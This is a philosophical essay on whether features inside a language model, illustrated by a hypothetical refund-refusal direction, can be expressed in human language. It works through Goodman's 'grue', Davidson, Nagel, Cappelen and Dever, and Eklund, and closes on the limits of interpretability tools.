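Suppose a company uses a language model to answer customers' emails, and a researcher studying the model finds a direction she numbers 2290. When an email strongly activates this direction, the model usually refuses a refund. When she removes the direction, the model grants more refunds. She finds the same direction using other methods that rely on different assumptions, but nobody can find anything the emails that activate it have in common.

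In one sense, a researcher can put the feature into words by coining "gloobish" for any email that activates direction 2290. *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (Cappelen and Dever, 2024) introduces "gloobish" in much this way, and gives another example of how little people learn from such a word. Someone who knows no Greek can stipulate that "iliadic" means whatever the opening words of the *Iliad* mean. English then has a word with that meaning, but its speakers know no more than if they had copied the Greek in quotation marks.

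The researcher can define "gloobish" mathematically because she has the model's weights. If h is the model's activation on an email and φ is the feature's direction, the email is gloobish when φ·h is above some threshold. She can apply this definition to any email, even one that nobody has sent. The definition uses only mathematics that people understand, so in this sense human language can express every feature that lies along a direction.

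But the formula may define the wrong thing. A direction that represents some property of emails could also respond to a few emails that lack the property, much as a person might mistake a fox for a dog. The formula defines every email that activates the direction as gloobish, so none of these responses could count as a mistake. It also gives people no way to recognize a gloobish email without running the model.

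### Grue emeralds

A definition can be short and clear but useless for reasoning about new cases. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to make this point. Something is grue if it is green and observed before some future date, say 1 January 2100, or if it is blue and not observed before then.

Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But an emerald first dug up in 2101 would be green on the first hypothesis and blue on the second. Everybody expects it to be green, including people who understand "grue" perfectly. Philosophers call a predicate (a word or phrase that is true of some things and false of others) projectible if its past instances are a reason to expect more of the same, as they are for "green" but not for "grue".

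Goodman argued that the date in the definition of "grue" can't be what sets it apart from "green". Its partner, "bleen", covers things that are blue if someone observes them before 2100 and green otherwise. People who grew up with these two words would have to mention the date to define "green".

Quine (1969) thinks people expect emeralds to be green rather than grue because of similarity, "however subjective". Two green emeralds look more alike than a green one and a blue one that both count as grue. He thinks people's initial standard of similarity is at least partly innate. He also shows that the problem affects plainer words than "grue". "Raven" and "black" are projectible, but "non-raven" and "non-black" are not, although anyone who understands the first pair understands the second.

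A network doesn't start with the human standard of similarity. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on relabelled pictures, and the networks learned a pattern that people couldn't see and applied it to new photographs. "Gloobish" may likewise be projectible for the model but not for people. On this view, direction 2290 stands for a concept that human language can express but that people find unnatural. People might still learn to use it, since their standard of similarity is only partly innate and leaves room for training. The chess grandmasters may have learned to use some of AlphaZero's concepts in this way.

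### Davidson on untranslatable languages

"Gloobish" is one foreign concept among many familiar ones. A model might instead have a whole system of concepts that no human language could express. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argues that the idea of such a system makes no sense.

Donald Davidson begins by identifying conceptual schemes with languages. If two languages can be translated into each other, their speakers share a scheme, so a wholly foreign scheme would be a language that nobody could translate into ours. But it is hard to say why such a thing would count as a language.

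Perhaps a model's internal representations count as a language because they organize the world. To do that, they must distinguish things in the world, and an interpreter who could tell which things they distinguished would already have begun to translate them.

A foreign scheme might instead count as a language because its sentences fit the evidence. Davidson replies that sentences that fit all possible evidence are true, so the scheme would have to be largely true but untranslatable. He then uses the logician Alfred Tarski's test for theories of truth. For each sentence of a language, the theory must yield a statement such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white", where the second half translates the German. Davidson infers that people have no understanding of truth in a language apart from translation. If so, they cannot make sense of a scheme that is largely true but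 untranslatable.

Davidson has a different argument for languages that people can translate in part. Suppose a ketch sails past and a friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." The friend may have mistaken one kind of boat for another. But if his eyesight is good and he had a clear view, he more probably uses "yawl" for what other people call a ketch. To interpret anyone, a listener has to assume that the speaker is right about most things, an assumption Davidson calls charity. Where speaker and listener seem to differ, no evidence can force the listener to conclude that their concepts differ and not just their beliefs.

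The argument from Tarski's test is open to doubt because the test sets out what a theorist must be able to write down, and a foreign language might have true sentences whose translations no human theorist could write. *Schemes and Rudiments* raises a different objection to the principle that all languages must be translatable, arguing that the principle is incompatible with any explanation of how people acquire languages and how languages evolve.

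Even if Davidson is right, his argument doesn't rule out single features that nobody can describe. He accepts that one language may have simple predicates that match no predicate at all in another. Interpreters can make sense of such gaps because they share a world of objects with the speakers and can translate most of what the speakers say. The researcher is in this position with direction 2290, because she can read the emails that the model processes and understands its replies.

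Davidson might still deny that 2290 is a concept. He doesn't separate language from speakers who have beliefs and intentions, and 2290 isn't a word the model uses to say anything. If the model has no beliefs, he would count 2290 only as a cause of its behaviour. But if the model has beliefs and could use a new word for 2290 in sentences it accepts as true, 2290 would be an unexpressed concept of the isolated kind he allows.

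### Nagel on facts beyond human concepts

In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, Nagel (1974) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in the same year. Most bats perceive the world by sonar, and Nagel thinks their experience has a specific character that people can't conceive of. He argues that bats have experiences, that people can conceive of an experience only by taking up the point of view of whoever has it, and that people can't take up a bat's. He concludes that there are facts no human language can express.

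Nagel argues that it can be meaningful to believe in a fact one can't conceive. He imagines Martians who try to work out what human experience is like but can't because of how their minds work. They might conclude that there is nothing precise it is like to be human, but people know that they would be wrong. The example also challenges Davidson's inference from what an interpreter could recognize to what makes sense.

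Nagel separates a modest claim from a bold one. The modest claim is that people will never acquire the concepts needed to represent some facts. For example, infinite numbers of different sizes would have existed even if the Black Death had killed everyone before the mathematician Georg Cantor discovered them. The bold claim is that people could never represent certain facts, however long the species lasted, because human minds can't work with the necessary concepts.

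The bold claim relies on Thomas Nagel's example of the bat, which critics dispute. According to The Ethics Centre's *Ethics Explainer*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that the most important features of a bat's consciousness could be observed from outside. Nagel himself admits that people may be able to imagine more than he supposes. Some blind people detect nearby objects by clicking their tongues or tapping a cane, and someone who knew what that was like might be able to imagine roughly what a bat's sonar is like.

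Nagel's argument is about experience, so it gives little reason to think that direction 2290 is inexpressible. He sees no comparable obstacle to human scientists learning how a bat's nervous system works, and he thinks a Martian without eyesight could understand lightning. Facts about which emails activate 2290 and how it affects refunds are objective in the same way. Only his general lesson applies to 2290: people can have good evidence for something they can't state. A follower of Nagel could therefore count 2290 as an unexpressed concept, but would need another argument to show that it must remain unexpressed.

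### Birds, patients and high pressure

Cappelen and Dever argue that AI systems could have alien content, which they define as content that is not human content. In their main example, people in a community are dying younger and nobody knows why. Researchers give a data-mining system medical records, weather patterns, crime reports, social media posts and traffic data. The system identifies a crucial factor and finds it in some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent area of high pressure.

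The factor could be an undiscovered disease, in which case people would need only a new name. It could also be a cause that cuts across categories such as "disease" and "violence", so that people would hardly know what sort of thing to look for. Even then, they would know that the system separates things that have the factor from things that don't. They might learn the category from examples, or find a human category close to it.

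Another imagined system makes maps and can redesign its methods. Over time it adopts stranger projections, mixes spatial relations with temporal and political ones, and uses symbols whose meanings all depend on one another, until nobody can read the maps. Adding one word to human vocabulary wouldn't make them readable, because the maps need not contain anything that works like a word, a name or a sentence.

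Even when a system's output uses familiar words, it may not mean what those words usually mean. If a system prints "Lucie is high risk", we need a further argument to show that the output means that Lucie is high risk. Cappelen and Dever suggest that a language model's English sentences might have a quite different type of content, such as constraints on probabilities.

These examples show what alien content would be like, and the data-mining case assumes that no human predicate, however complex, matches the factor. If the system found the factor by linear regression, a mathematician could write out the formula, which would be a complex predicate. Cappelen and Dever could reply that a rule for picking out the cases need not reveal what they have in common. That is reasonable, but it is the same difference that "grue" illustrates between defining a concept and being able to think with it.

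### Why translation might fail

Quine and Davidson describe a method for working out an unknown language from scratch by observing what its speakers accept as true and in what circumstances. Quine called it radical translation. If it always produced a translation, no content would be alien, but Cappelen and Dever give two reasons to doubt that it would.

Even where the method applies, an interpreter could recognize that a system is sorting objects intelligently and still find no human category that sorts them the same way. This is less of a challenge to Davidson than it seems, since he allows for predicates in one language that have no match in another.

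Cappelen and Dever give more weight to the possibility that the method doesn't apply to AI systems at all. It requires an interpreter to attribute beliefs and desires, rational action or knowledge to the speaker, depending on the version. Current AI systems may have none of these, or only something loosely like them. Davidson could agree and conclude that such a system has no language to translate. The dispute is then whether something without beliefs can have content, as Cappelen and Dever think it can.

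That requires a different account of where meaning comes from. Metasemantics is the study of what makes words mean what they do. On one well-known account, "Aristotle" refers to Aristotle because a chain of uses leads from present speakers back to him. An alien metasemantics would be a source of meaning unlike any that human words have. Cappelen and Dever suggest that what GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, means by "snow is white" might depend on how Common Crawl, a web archive used in its training, extracts and stores text. They accept that not just anything can be a source of meaning. Someone who claims that a pet rock means "it is snowing" because of its quartz crystals has to explain how crystals could give it that meaning. One way to judge such claims is by whether attributing content is useful. Attributing content to people's mental states helps to explain their actions and assess whether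 they are rational. If attributing certain contents to a system's states similarly helps to assess how well the system does its job, that is a reason to believe the states have those contents.

Direction 2290 could pass this test. If the model's job is to refuse fraudulent claims, and refusals that follow 2290 are correct more often than chance, it is reasonable to say the direction represents something about the emails. Cappelen and Dever could then call it an unexpressed concept. If the refusals were no better than random, the intervention would still show that 2290 affects refunds, but we would have less reason to think it represents anything.

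### Bridging and integration

Cappelen and Dever propose two ways for people to deal with alien content. One is bridging, which means finding a human content that can stand in for it. The stand-in might be merely similar, or it might cover only part of the original, as a verbal description covers only part of what a painting shows. It might also play a similar role. For example, "Ouch" expresses pain while "I am in pain" reports it, but someone who mistakes one for the other will still understand most of what matters.

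Researchers who write descriptions of latents are already bridging. The description "emails from people who sound as though they expect a refusal" would be a useful bridge if it picked out most gloobish emails. But a researcher could have this description and still lack the model's concept, and the emails that fit only one of the two may be the ones she most needs to understand.

In integration, people acquire the alien content itself by deferring to the system's use of it. In the easy version, which Cappelen and Dever call semantic deference, "gloobish" is short for "has the feature that the model picks out". "Iliadic" is another case of this. They prefer metasemantic deference, in which people defer to the model to fix what the word means, but the model isn't part of the meaning. If the model is picking out some property P, then "gloobish" means P. Kripke similarly holds that samples fix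 what "gold" refers to.

They are unsure whether people can defer to a machine the way a patient defers to a doctor about the word "arthritis". The patient respects the doctor and assumes that she knows more about it. A model may not know anything, and respecting it may make no sense. Even if people can defer to a model, that deference might not be what gives the model's words their meaning.

A practical sign that integration has worked is that people can tell when the model is wrong. Suppose the company's staff begin to use "gloobish" after watching the model for a year. If they can only repeat its classifications, they have just learned a name for its output. But if they start to say that an email activated 2290 but isn't really gloobish, and later evidence tends to support them, they have probably acquired the concept, even if none of them can define it.

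### Strange words and strange structures

Eklund, in *AI and Alien Languages*, replies that Cappelen and Dever's examples differ in kind. He compares the data-mining case to "grue". The system's predicate might be so odd that people could never learn it in practice, but it would still be a predicate, as many words in human languages are. Eklund reserves "alien" for languages with a different structure. Such a language might build sentences out of parts that are neither names nor predicates, or it might describe the world with some kind of representation other than true or false sentences. By this standard, direction 2290 is unnatural but not alien, because it only sorts emails in an unfamiliar way.

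A language that looks alien may still have a familiar structure. "Socrates Plato" makes no sense as an English sentence, and a language made up of such strings might seem alien. But its speakers could use two names in a row to mean that the bearers are identical, in which case the string would mean that Socrates is Plato. Eklund adds that it is easy to invent symbols and match them with possible states of the world, but harder to say when such a system represents anything. One option is to ask whether some possible thinker could use it, and what structure that thinker's own representations would have. He isn't sure how far he accepts this approach.

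Eklund believes that structurally alien languages are possible, mainly because he has found no good argument that they aren't. Davidson wrote that anyone who fails to understand predication fails to understand how any sentence works. Eklund thinks this claim is based only on familiar languages, and he doesn't accept that Davidson's earlier argument against foreign conceptual schemes supports it. He also isn't convinced that every language must have truth conditions. A language might be built around what its users can prove, without any concern for truth as such.

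Eklund is more doubtful about the metasemantics. Cappelen and Dever ask what makes words mean what they do, then what makes that the source of their meaning, and they are willing to keep asking such questions without end. Eklund thinks a single general theory could cover all possible languages, with the accounts of particular languages as special cases, which would avoid the endless series. He also notes that philosophers didn't need AI to see that theories based on human beings may be too narrow. Davidson had already imagined Swampman, an exact copy of a person, created by chance. Swampman seems to have thoughts but lacks the evolutionary history that some theories require.

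Eklund does, however, think AI is a relevant case for structure. He draws on the philosopher Gabe Dupre, who defends Noam Chomsky's view that people learn language using innate structures specific to it. Deep learning uses general methods instead. If Dupre is right, a model's English sentences might have a different structure from human sentences with the same words. Eklund calls this speculation and says it may be most reasonable to suppose that the sentences mean the same. He thinks the possibility is more serious for a language that AI systems develop by themselves, since nothing would require it to have the structure of a human language.

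Probes and sparse autoencoders are poorly suited to finding such a structure because researchers use them to look for directions, which work much like predicates. A direction is more or less active on each input, as "warm" is more or less true of each day. Researchers can therefore find even grue-like features such as 2290. But if a model represented something as the imagined map-maker does, they might see only persistent reconstruction error, or they might see a set of latents with ordinary names, just as separate latents for Monday and Tuesday can hide the circle on which a model arranges the days of the week.
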